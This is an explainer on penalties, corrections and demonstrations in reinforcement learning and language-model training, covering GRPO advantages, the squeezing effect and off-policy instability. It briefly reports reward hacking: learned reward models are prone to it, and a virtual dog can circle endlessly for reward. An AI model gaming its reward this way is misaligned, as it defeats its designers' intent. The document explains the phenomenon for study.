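# Negative and corrective feedback in reinforcement learning and language-model training

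## Four ways to tell a learner it was wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for each, and shifts its behaviour towards the actions that score well. The program may control a robot, play a game, or be a language model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Much of what the program does is wrong, especially early on. Its trainers can penalise the mistakes, supply better answers, ignore the mistakes and provide good examples, or train the program to catch its own mistakes.

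People were choosing between forms of feedback before language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces learning from human rewards, advice and critique back to the early 2000s. The forms have multiplied since, and *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts them along nine dimensions. Four forms cover most of the evidence on mistakes, and one wrong sum shows how they differ.

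### One wrong sum

Suppose a language model gets the question "What is 17 × 24?" It writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 58, and that the total is 398. The right answer is 408. The error is in the second product, which should be 68.

| Signal | What the learner receives |
|---|---|
| Penalty | Its own attempt, with a score of −1 |
| Correction | Its own attempt, with the note "17 × 4 is 68, so the total is 408" |
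| Demonstration | A solution by someone who never saw the attempt: 340 plus 68 makes 408 |
| Repair transcript | "17 × 4 is 58. No, 7 × 4 is 28, so it is 68. The total is 408." |

A penalty lowers the probability of what the learner did without showing what it should have done, so how much it teaches depends heavily on the probabilities the learner already gives the alternatives. Suppose a model answers a multiplication problem with 398 when the correct answer is 408. If it had spread its probability evenly over the 900 three-digit numbers, ruling out 398 would leave 899 candidates and provide less than two thousandths of a bit of information, while telling the model the answer would provide nearly ten bits. If it had instead given 398 a probability of 60% and 408 a probability of 25%, as a model that can almost multiply might, ruling out 398 would make 408 the clear favourite.

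A correction responds to the particular attempt. It can be complete, as in the table, or partial, such as "too low" or "check the second product". Somebody has to find the fault, which usually takes more work than noticing that the total is wrong.

The demonstration contains the same 408 and 68, but it doesn't mark the second product as the place where this learner goes wrong. The line about 340, which the model already had right, gets as much weight as the line the model needed. Demonstrations also require a teacher who can do the task well, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that learners trained on them struggle to outperform the demonstrator.

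A repair transcript differs from the others because it contains the error. The useful part is the middle sentence, where the writer notices the mistake and recomputes. A model that learns to do this can apply it to sums that no trainer marked.

### From a score to a change in behaviour

A learner's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions; in a language model, it is the set of probabilities that the model gives to possible outputs. A *reward* is the number that a person, a program or another model attaches to an output. Policy-gradient methods, which dominate reinforcement learning for language models, join the two in one rule. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on training language models with human feedback, writes it roughly like this:

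$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability of output $a$ after prompt $s$. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta$, gives the direction to move those numbers to make the output more likely. Training moves them in that direction if the score $\Psi$ is positive. A penalty is a negative $\Psi$, which moves them in the opposite direction and makes the output less likely.

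Using the raw reward as $\Psi$ makes training noisy, so most methods subtract a baseline, an estimate of how well the learner usually does in the same situation. The difference is the *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse this output did than the learner's average.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes other training methods in the same way. Each adjusts the probability of some text, and they differ in where the text comes from and in the number that multiplies the adjustment. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the text comes from a prepared dataset and the multiplier is always 1. Fine-tuning on the demonstration therefore raises the probability of every token in it and penalizes none of the model's own attempts. Fine-tuning on the repair transcript also raises the probability of every token, including "17 × 4 is 58", unless the trainers exclude the faulty step from the calculation.

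Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a judgement about which response in each pair is better. The solution ending in 408 would be preferred and the one ending in 398 rejected. In the older method, trainers use many such pairs to fit a reward model, a second network that predicts the judgement as a score, and then run reinforcement learning against that score. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs without a reward model. It widens the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses, relative to the gap in a frozen copy of the starting model. Because the objective depends only on this gap, the probability of the 408 solution can fall during training, as long as the probability of the 398 solution falls by a larger factor.

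*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* replaces the judge with a program. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the best-known case. The model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 attempts at each question and put each final answer in a fixed format so that a rule could compare it with the known answer. It received one reward for accuracy and another, equally weighted, for following the format. DeepSeek used no human-written reasoning to train this model, and the accuracy reward ignored how the model had reached its answer. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models in this training because it had found them prone to *reward hacking*, in which a learner scores well without doing what the designers wanted.

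The same run produced text that looks like self-correction. Partway through an algebra problem, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait.", noted an "aha moment" and went back to the original equation. The word "wait" suddenly became more common in its reflections at about that stage of training. DeepSeek had not explicitly taught the model to do this. The printed transcript shows the model reconsidering, but it breaks off before an answer, and the second attempt begins with the same squaring step as the first, so it doesn't show that the model fixed a mistake.

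### When a reward of zero is a penalty

Many verifiable-reward systems pay 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is natural to read the 0 as an absence of feedback. Under *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the method that *DeepSeekMath* introduced and R1-Zero used, that reading is usually mistaken. GRPO has the model attempt the same question several times and takes the group's own average as the baseline:

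$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts and std is their standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around the average.

If a model makes eight attempts at 17 × 24 and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update therefore lowers the probability of all six wrong attempts, even though their reward was zero. Changing the reward for a wrong answer to −1 would leave the advantages the same, because the mean would drop to −0.5 and the standard deviation would double to 0.866.

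(Some software divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation, which shrinks the figures to +1.62 and −0.54. A worked example in Hugging Face's course documentation follows that convention and gets ±0.94 for a group with four of eight correct, where the formula used here gives ±1.)

The size of the penalty depends on how many of the other attempts in the group were correct. If a share $p$ of the group is correct, each correct attempt gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$.

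| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The same wrong answer, 398, gets a penalty seven times as large when it is the only wrong answer in a group of eight as when seven of the eight are wrong. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so raising one attempt's advantage must lower others, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. The update over the whole group is largest when the answers split evenly between right and wrong, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

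In the top row of the table, all eight attempts are wrong, so each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that a separate term in the objective still holds the model near a reference version of itself. That term has nothing to do with multiplication. A plain −1 with no baseline would at least have lowered the probability of all eight answers, and a correction would have supplied the right answer, 408, which the model never found.

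Groups in which every attempt is wrong are common. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) found that in a training run with 16 attempts per question, nearly 45% of groups were entirely wrong early on and about 35% were at the end. Some methods discard these groups. *NGRPO* (2025) describes one, DAPO, that removes all-wrong and all-correct groups before the update, and argues that this wastes the wrong answers.

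When the reward depends only on the final answer, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so the correct line "17 × 20 is 340" gets the same −0.58 as the faulty line after it. *DeepSeekMath* also tests a version that scores each reasoning step, which reduces the problem but requires a model that can judge steps.

### What "negative reinforcement" means

Psychologists call a consequence reinforcement if it makes a behaviour more frequent, and punishment if it makes the behaviour less frequent. Either kind is "positive" if something is added and "negative" if something is removed. Negative reinforcement therefore *strengthens* a behaviour by removing something unpleasant.

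Heidenreich and Pedersen (2026), in *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare*, describe a tiger at Copenhagen Zoo that behaved aggressively towards a caregiver. When aggression makes the person back away, the retreat reinforces the aggression. Their remedy also uses negative reinforcement, but the person backs away after more desirable behaviour instead. They suspect that the everyday connotations of "negative" help discourage zoo staff from using the method.

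Machine-learning papers often use "negative reinforcement" to mean nearly the opposite of what it means in psychology. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a wrong answer receives −1 and becomes less likely, which a psychologist would call punishment. The paper's full term, "negative sample reinforcement", makes sense as reinforcement learning applied to negative samples. The word "penalty" avoids the confusion.

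The zero reward also has a counterpart in psychology, where withholding an expected reward traditionally counts as negative punishment. *Medial prefrontal cortex suppresses reward-seeking behavior with risk of punishment* disputes this, based on experiments in which some actions led to an air puff and others to no reward. The air puff did punish the action, but the missing reward worked more like positive reinforcement for "doing nothing". For a language model, the two descriptions are largely equivalent, because its probabilities must sum to one and any probability 398 loses goes to other outputs.

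### Sign and information

Corrections and penalties differ both in sign and in how much they reveal. In the example, the correction contained the number 408 and the location of the slip, and the penalty contained neither. If an experiment finds that a model learns faster from corrections, the reason could be this extra information, or it could be that pushing towards good behaviour works better than pushing away from bad. A plain comparison of the two signals cannot separate these explanations.

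Feedback can penalize a wrong answer without supplying the right one, or supply the right one without a penalty. Kaufmann and colleagues describe several ways researchers have used interventions, in which a person takes over from a machine that is about to fail. One group treated the takeover itself as a negative reward for whatever the machine had just done. Another ignored the takeover and used the person's actions as examples to copy. A third option they report, treating the corrected behaviour as preferred to the original, provides both the penalty and the answer. In the running example, a trainer could fine-tune on the 408 solution alone, or train on the pair with 408 preferred to 398. Both methods include the right answer, but only the pair also pushes against the wrong one. Comparing methods like these reveals much more about the effect of penalties than comparing "wrong" with a full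 explanation.

More detailed feedback sometimes adds little. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, analysed a dataset with preferences, scores and written comments on the same responses. The preferences alone held most of the information needed to recover the annotators' overall preference, and the scores and comments added only a little. This test favours preference labels because its target was itself a preference. The survey concludes that binary labels and scores are not enough to locate the faulty step in a chain of reasoning.

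Some penalties are more useful than others. If the correct answer is 408, marking 398 wrong helps a model that nearly has the sum right more than marking 7 wrong. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near-misses give a much stronger learning signal than random wrong answers. Rewards and penalties also carry different amounts of information, even when a checker can only mark answers right or wrong. Marking 408 right settles the question, while marking 398 wrong removes one candidate. Zhu and colleagues used the same kind of checker and trained models on only the correct or only the incorrect attempts. The difference in information remains even there, though the experiment is about as close as anyone gets to varying only the sign of the feedback.

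The methods also differ in who wrote the text the model learns from, which often goes unnoticed. Penalties usually fall on text that the current model has just produced (*on-policy* learning), whereas corrections and demonstrations tend to come from somebody else (*off-policy*). *DeepSeekMath* shows that this difference can matter by itself. It compared two methods that both reinforce correct answers and ignore wrong ones, one drawing its attempts from the starting model and the other from the model as it changed. The second did clearly better later in training. GRPO, which does penalise wrong answers, beat both, but the penalties' share of the gain is unknown because GRPO in that experiment also took its scores from a learned reward model and scaled each update by them, while the other two used a plain right-or-wrong rule.

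## Mathematical analysis of penalties and corrections

Penalizing one output always changes the probabilities of others, and the mathematics of the model's output layer determines which ones gain. The same mathematics explains why a penalty that is safe on a model's current attempts can be destructive on old ones.

### From scores to probabilities

Before choosing a token, a language model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The score is called a *logit* and can be any number. The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

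$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged.

The policy-gradient rule needs the gradient of $\log p_y$, where $y$ is the output that the trainer rewards or penalises. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The first term has a derivative of 1 with respect to $z_y$ and 0 with respect to every other logit. The second term contributes $-p_i$ for every logit $z_i$, including $z_y$. (*Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) reaches an equivalent result through the quotient rule.) For a penalty of −1 and a learning rate $\eta$, the update is therefore

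$$\Delta z_y = -\eta(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\, p_i \quad \text{for } i \neq y$$

Penalizing an output $y$ lowers its logit and raises the logit of every other output in proportion to that other output's current probability. Reinforcing $y$ reverses the direction of both changes.

### One update on four candidates

Suppose a model answering 17 × 24 gives 398 a probability of 0.50, 418 a probability of 0.30, 388 a probability of 0.15, and the right answer, 408, a probability of 0.05. Each answer counts as a single output, and $\eta$ is 1, which makes the step larger than in real training so that the changes are easy to see.

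Penalising 398 lowers its logit by 0.50 and raises the other three by 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Training on 408 raises its logit by 0.95 and lowers the others by 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15.

| Update | 398 | 418 | 388 | 408 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Penalise 398 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Train on 408 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Penalise 408 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

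After the penalty, 398 is no longer the most likely answer, but about three quarters of the probability it loses goes to 418, which is also wrong. The correct answer, 408, gains less than one percentage point. Training on 408 instead more than triples its probability.

Some of that difference comes from step size, because the update towards 408 changes the logits almost twice as much overall. Scaling up the penalty to match would still leave 408 at about 0.06, so most of the difference comes from supplying the answer. The equation contains only an output and a sign, so a correction that supplies 408, a demonstration that ends in 408 and a reward for a lucky guess of 408 all produce the same update here.

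Looking at a single penalty makes training on the model's current attempts seem worse than it is. After the first update, 418 is the most likely answer, so it is also the most likely to be sampled and penalised next. Averaged over all the answers the model might sample, penalising every wrong answer gives exactly the same update as rewarding only 408. Both raise the logit of 408 by 0.0475 and lower that of 398 by 0.025. The two schemes differ only by a constant added to every reward, which does not affect the average on-policy update.

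Zhu and colleagues trained some models only on their correct attempts and others only on their incorrect ones. As written, the two objectives differ by a constant, so they have identical gradients. The differences they measured must come from the implementation, which uses eight attempts per question, averages over tokens and makes several updates per batch.

### The squeezing effect

The last row of the table shows that penalising a wrong answer that was already unlikely can make the right answer less likely and another wrong answer more likely. Suppose the question is 19 × 22 and the model gives the same four answers the same probabilities. The right answer is now 418, and the penalty falls on 408, whose probability drops from 0.05 to about 0.01. The most likely answer, 398, is also wrong, but it gains 0.08. That is twice what 408 lost, and the rest comes from 418 and 388.

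Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the *squeezing effect*. They proved, for a simple softmax classifier, that the penalised output always falls and that the most probable of the other outputs always rises. The rest can go either way. An output whose logit rises can still lose probability if other logits rise by more. For a small step, the probability of an output $i$ rises only if

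$$p_i + p_y > \sum_k p_k^2$$

The sum on the right measures how concentrated the probabilities are, and is 0.365 in the example. When 408 is penalised, another answer needs a probability above 0.315 to gain, and only 398 has one. When 398 is penalised, its own probability of 0.50 already exceeds 0.365, so every other answer gains. The inequality also explains why, as Ren and Sutherland describe, squeezing gets worse as the penalised output becomes less likely and as the distribution becomes more peaked.

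They checked this on a classifier with 50 classes. When every class had a probability near 0.02, penalising one spread its probability evenly over the others. They then used a distribution with most of its probability on classes 5 to 11. Penalising class 11, the most likely class, moved probability to classes 6, 9 and 10. Penalising class 42, which had a probability of roughly 0.00001, sharply raised the probability of class 11 and lowered even those of classes 6, 9 and 10. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced the pattern, but the shift it reports for an already unlikely class is only about three in a million. When the most likely class already has nearly all the probability, it can gain little more.

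The language-model experiments used DPO on Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Ren and Sutherland trained on 5,000 preference pairs written by other models or people, and tracked the log-probabilities of several kinds of response, including rephrasings of the preferred and rejected ones. Almost all of these log-probabilities fell, including that of the preferred response (an effect called likelihood displacement, which researchers have examined in more detail in preference-training experiments). To find where the probability went, they followed the preferred response token by token and recorded the model's top choice at each position. The total log-probability of these top choices rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, or passes through the data. In supervised fine-tuning, the log-probability of the preferred response had risen only from −130 to −90. The top choices that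 gain probability need not be good text, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may be why models trained with DPO for too long start repeating phrases.

As a remedy, they fine-tuned the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before running DPO. The rejected responses were then no longer improbable when DPO began to penalize them, so the penalties caused less squeezing. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku compared this model with one fine-tuned on only the preferred responses. Before DPO, the modified model was slightly worse, winning about 47% of comparisons with either judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% according to Claude. Adding the rejected responses also doubled the number of fine-tuning examples, which may account for some of the gain, but the model's worse result before DPO is evidence that extra training doesn't explain all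 of it.

Researchers disagree about how the proportional rule affects a model's diversity. Zhu and colleagues interpret it as a gentle reranking that moves probability to plausible alternatives. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same rule but concludes that "rich-get-richer" dynamics push the model irreversibly towards a few dominant answers. Diversity can rise or fall in the four-answer example. Entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, starts at 1.65 bits, rises to 1.73 after a penalty on 398, and falls to 1.43 after a penalty on 408. On-policy sampling makes the rise more likely, because the model produces 398 ten times as often as 408. Squeezing is therefore mainly a danger when penalising text that the model would rarely write, and Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, accordingly attributes it to "improperly applied" gradient ascent.

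### Confident mistakes

The factor $(1-p_y)$ in the update creates the opposite problem when a model is nearly certain of a wrong answer. Suppose it gives 398 a probability of 0.999 and 408 the remaining 0.001. A penalty on 398 moves each logit by 0.001 and raises the probability of 408 from 0.1% to 0.1002%. A correction, which trains the model on 408, moves each logit by 0.999 and raises that probability to 0.73%. With the same learning rate throughout, making the two answers equally likely takes about 500 penalties or four corrections.

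Group-based training weakens the penalty further. If this model makes eight attempts, all of them will be wrong more than 99% of the time, and GRPO then gives every attempt zero advantage. Rewarding correct attempts doesn't help much either, since only one attempt in a thousand is correct. The correction moves the model quickly because it comes from outside the model and supplies an answer the model would almost never have sampled.

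A weak penalty is desirable for harmless tokens in a wrong solution, such as "the total is". Zhu and colleagues point out that the $(1-p_y)$ factor weakens the penalty on grammatical tokens the model predicts confidently, which preserves what it learned in pretraining. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) builds the same protection into its own penalty, whose gradient vanishes as a token's probability approaches 1 and is largest at moderate probabilities. The paper justifies this by noting that tokens with probability above 0.9 are mostly uninformative syntax, but the formula does not distinguish them from a wrong digit predicted with the same confidence.

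### Penalties on old answers

In on-policy training, a model learns only from answers generated by its current version. Each penalty makes the model less likely to repeat a bad answer, so penalties for that answer become less frequent on their own. Few training systems are entirely on-policy, however. Some machines generate answers while others update the model, so the model may have changed by the time an answer is used. Generating text also takes enough computation that trainers want to use each answer more than once.

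In the 19 × 22 example, suppose the trainer penalises the wrong answer 408 five times from a stored dataset, without sampling anything new. The probability of 408 drops from 0.05 to about 0.00002, while that of the most likely answer, 398, which is also wrong, rises from 0.50 to 0.93. The fifth penalty is no weaker than the first, because $(1-p_y)$ approaches 1 as the penalised answer becomes rare.

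Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, put the problem in terms of the objective. (REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method.) If $\mu$ is the policy that generated the data and $\pi$ the one in training, rewards of +1 and −1 give

$$J = \sum_{\text{right}} \mu(y) \log \pi(y) \; - \sum_{\text{wrong}} \mu(y) \log \pi(y)$$

The first sum can't exceed zero, but the second has no upper bound, because $-\log \pi(y)$ grows without limit as the probability of any single wrong answer approaches zero. Training can keep improving this objective indefinitely without making the model any better at the task.

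In a test on Llama 3 8B with GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, plain REINFORCE improved accuracy at first, then severely degraded the model as it moved away from the version that had generated the training data. By the end, most of its outputs lacked the phrase "The answer is", which the scoring program searched for.

### Lowering the baseline

Discarding the wrong answers cures the instability, at the cost of whatever they could have taught. A less drastic option is to shrink the penalties relative to the rewards, which Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, do by lowering the baseline. If $V$ is the baseline and $V^\mu$ the average reward in the stored data, the average update to the logit of answer $y$ is

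$$\Delta z_y = \eta \left[ \mu(y)\,(r(y) - V) - (V^\mu - V)\,\pi(y) \right]$$

The first term stays constant during training on a fixed dataset, while the second depends on the model's current probability for $y$. When $V$ is below $V^\mu$, the second term counteracts increases in an answer's probability, and training settles at a mixture of answers. When $V = V^\mu$, the second term vanishes, and the answer with the largest first term eventually gets all the probability. When $V$ is above $V^\mu$, the second term changes sign and amplifies increases in an answer's probability.

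Arnal and colleagues proved that if the baseline is below $V^\mu$, the average reward of the policy that produced the data, training leads to a policy that is at least as good and still gives many different answers. If the baseline is at or above $V^\mu$, that guarantee fails and the policy usually ends up giving only one answer. In a simulated choice among 100 options, the number of options the policy still chose dropped abruptly to one as the baseline crossed the average reward of 0.54.

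GRPO's usual baseline, the group average, is exactly at the threshold. GRPO also limits the size of each update, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but experiments on language models roughly matched the prediction. Arnal and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, a set of competition problems, and every 250 steps they replaced the model that generated the data. All seven runs with the average as the baseline collapsed, while seven runs with a baseline 0.1 lower stayed stable. In a group of eight answers with two right, where right answers score +1 and wrong ones −1, that shift changes the weight of a right answer from 1.5 to 1.6 and that of a wrong one from −0.5 to −0.4.

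When every attempt in a group is wrong, the shift leaves each one 0.1 above the baseline, so training slightly reinforces all of them. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains this by splitting the lowered-baseline update into ordinary REINFORCE plus a term that trains the model to imitate an older version of itself. This term keeps the model close to that version whether or not the older answers were good.

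*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) independently compared the asymmetric method with GRPO in a single setting and found a modest advantage. The asymmetric method averaged 48.4% on seven maths benchmarks, against 46.4% for GRPO. It did worse than GRPO on all three sets of AMC and AIME competition problems and better on the other four benchmarks.

Equal and opposite advantages don't always balance in practice. *ASymPO* (2026) notes that each response's contribution to the loss also depends on its log-probability under the current model. If the right and wrong responses in a group have drifted to different probabilities, one side can dominate the loss even though the advantages sum to zero.

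### Giving the penalty a stopping point

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, studied when an off-policy update leaves the best possible policy unchanged once training has reached it. For a broad class of updates, they found two ways to ensure this. One is to reweight each complete answer by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. This ratio is a product of the ratios for each token, so its variance typically grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

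The other way is a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from a reference model, combined with the group average as the baseline. The effective reward becomes

$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the charge. As a wrong answer becomes rarer than it was in the reference model, the logarithm turns negative and the effective reward rises. Eventually it equals the average and the penalty disappears. With a reward gap of 1 between right and wrong and $\beta = 0.5$, training stops once the odds of the wrong answer against the right one have fallen to about a seventh of their original value. Cao and colleagues also interpret the lowered baseline of Arnal and colleagues as a form of pessimism, the standard precaution in offline reinforcement learning against trusting actions that the data barely cover.

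Le Roux and colleagues object that KL penalties and lowered baselines achieve stability by partly ignoring wrong answers. They instead multiply each penalty by $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$, capped at 1, where $\pi$ is the current model and $\mu$ is the older model that wrote the answer. Rewards stay at full strength. If a wrong answer had a probability of 5% under the old model and has 1% now, its penalty gets a weight of 0.2. The weight approaches zero as the answer's probability does, and they prove that this gives the objective an upper bound. With any minimum weight above zero, the objective no longer has an upper bound.

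On GSM8K, this method was clearly more accurate than training on right answers alone. Le Roux and colleagues also varied the balance between right and wrong answers by choosing the data and by changing the baseline. Accuracy peaked when right answers carried 10–20% of the total weight, whether they made up 10% or 50% of the dataset. In a later experiment, they kept one right answer per problem and filled the rest of each batch with wrong ones. Accuracy was 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for ordinary sampling.

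This seems to contradict Arnal and colleagues, who recommend giving right answers more weight than wrong ones. But their penalties stay at full strength however rare an answer becomes, so the only protection is to keep the total small. If each penalty shrinks as the wrong answer becomes rarer, a trainer can use many more of them. The capped ratio is only part of what keeps such training stable. Uncapped ratios did equally well on GSM8K while a separate limit on the size of each update was in force, but they harmed the model when Le Roux and colleagues loosened that limit and used data with 60% wrong answers.

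*Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to continuous actions, such as the angle of a robot's joint. A common policy for these draws the action from a bell curve. A penalty pushes the centre of the curve away from the bad action, and the push grows with the distance. If the centre starts 2 units away and each penalty increases the distance by 10%, fifty penalties for the same bad action leave it about 235 units away. With a softmax policy, the push on the penalised logit never exceeds $\eta$, but both kinds of policy keep moving for as long as the penalty is repeated.

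They also find a threshold where penalties and rewards carry equal total weight, which for a fixed dataset is the same condition as $V = V^\mu$. Below this threshold, penalties can move the policy beyond any average of the good examples, which rewards alone cannot do. If the good actions average 10, the bad ones average 8 and the penalties have half the weight of the rewards, the policy settles at 12. Raising the penalties to nine tenths of the rewards moves it to 28. Whether 12 is better than 10 depends on the task, and Huo and colleagues found cases where a moderate overshoot improved the reward.

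One remedy leaves a penalty unchanged while the bad action is still reasonably likely, then shrinks it exponentially once the action is less likely than a chosen threshold. Scaling down all penalties by a constant also works, but only if the trainer chooses the constant to suit the balance of good and bad examples. The exponential version eventually pulls a Gaussian policy back whatever that balance is, provided the data stay fixed. With a softmax policy, a penalised answer's probability still falls towards zero, but more slowly.

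### Networks that share parameters

Most of these proofs treat the logits as numbers that training can adjust freely, whereas real training adjusts weights shared across all prompts and tokens. Arnal and colleagues assume a separate adjustable logit for each answer, and Cao and colleagues define their stationary points for a similar table of logits. Ren and Sutherland's proof changes only the final layer of a classifier. Huo and colleagues analyse the policy's outputs one situation at a time.

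A small enough gradient step that penalises an answer still can't raise that answer's probability, because it moves the weights in the direction that lowers that probability fastest. Where the freed probability goes is much less certain. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that the output layer compresses the training signal from one dimension per vocabulary token to the much smaller width of the network's internal state, which in Llama 3 8B is a reduction from about 128,000 dimensions to 4,096. The change that reaches the logits can therefore point in a substantially different direction from the proportional update in the equations.

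Training on one output also changes the probability of similar outputs. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, rephrasings of rejected responses fell in probability faster than rephrasings of preferred ones, although neither appeared in the training data. A penalty on 398 might therefore make 408 less likely too, if the network represents the two solutions similarly. Fine-tuning on the answer to one question likewise raised that answer's probability as a response to unrelated questions, which Ren and Sutherland offer as an explanation for some hallucinations.

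Collapse also does more harm when many problems share one network. A policy for a single problem can collapse to one good answer and lose nothing, but Arnal and colleagues observe that a language model needs its diversity to handle all the other prompts. In their runs, accuracy fell on the training problems as well as the test problems.

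## Experiments on how people reward and punish a learner

A policy-gradient update uses a reward the same way whether a program or a person supplied it. But people don't score behaviour the way a program does, so an algorithm that treats their scores like a program's rewards can learn behaviour they didn't intend to teach.

### Praise in Sophie's Kitchen

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake in a video game. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states. The robot used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward from taking each action in each state. Trainers dragged the mouse up or down to give any reward between −1 and +1, and all but one successfully taught the task.

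On average, 69.8% of a trainer's rewards were positive. Most trainers already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly, which counts against Thomaz and colleagues' initial suspicion that the robot was simply earning more praise as it improved. Several trainers said in interviews that they believed the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Another possible reason is that a penalty changes the robot's estimates without causing a visible reaction, so a trainer may conclude that criticism is useless and stop giving it.

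The proposed remedy was to have the robot undo a punished action where it could, for example by putting down an object it had just picked up. A later version of the game included this. According to a summary on the website CogSci Summaries, trainers no longer felt that the robot was ignoring their negative rewards, and it learned faster. But a robot that undoes an action is treating the penalty as an instruction to go back, which is a partial correction, so the faster learning can't be attributed to the penalty alone. People may well intend something like this when they punish. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argue in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* that negative feedback concerns both the past action and what the learner should do next.

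Trainers also rewarded actions the learner hadn't taken yet. The game let them attach a reward to an object, and 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. That made sense only as a hint to pick it up, but the algorithm treated it as an ordinary reward for the current situation. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes an interface that separates the two uses of reward, with one pair of buttons for what the robot does and another for what it signals it intends to do.

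*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) notes that the surplus of praise can keep a robot from reaching optimal behaviour. A uniform bonus would cancel out, on average, in a single multiplication problem, but in a task with many steps and an end point it rewards the learner for prolonging the task.

### The dog that never goes home

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog on a three-by-three grid of tiles. The correct route from the bottom left tile follows a path up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner. The other four tiles are garden.

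In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online judged 24 isolated moves, each by a different dog, covering every possible step on the grid. They scored each move on a slider that ran from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to "a few delicious treats" (+1). Ho and colleagues then added up each person's scores along a loop that goes up twice and right once on the path, down twice through the garden, and left to the start. The totals averaged +1.20, and 36 of the 39 were positive. People punished the dog for entering the garden, but their rewards for the path and for leaving the garden outweighed the punishments, so a learner that maximises total reward could repeat the loop for ever.

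A shorter loop makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose a trainer gives +0.5 for each correct step, −0.5 for stepping into the garden and +1 for entering the house. From the tile beside the door, going in earns 1 and ends the exercise. Stepping down into the garden, left onto the path, up and right also earns 1, and it brings the dog back to the same tile, ready to start again. Reward-learning algorithms usually multiply each later reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay, which makes endless circling worth

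$$\frac{0.5\,(-1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3)}{1 - \gamma^4}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ this is about 2.1, more than twice the value of going in. With $\gamma = 0.8$ it is about 0.8, so the dog goes home.

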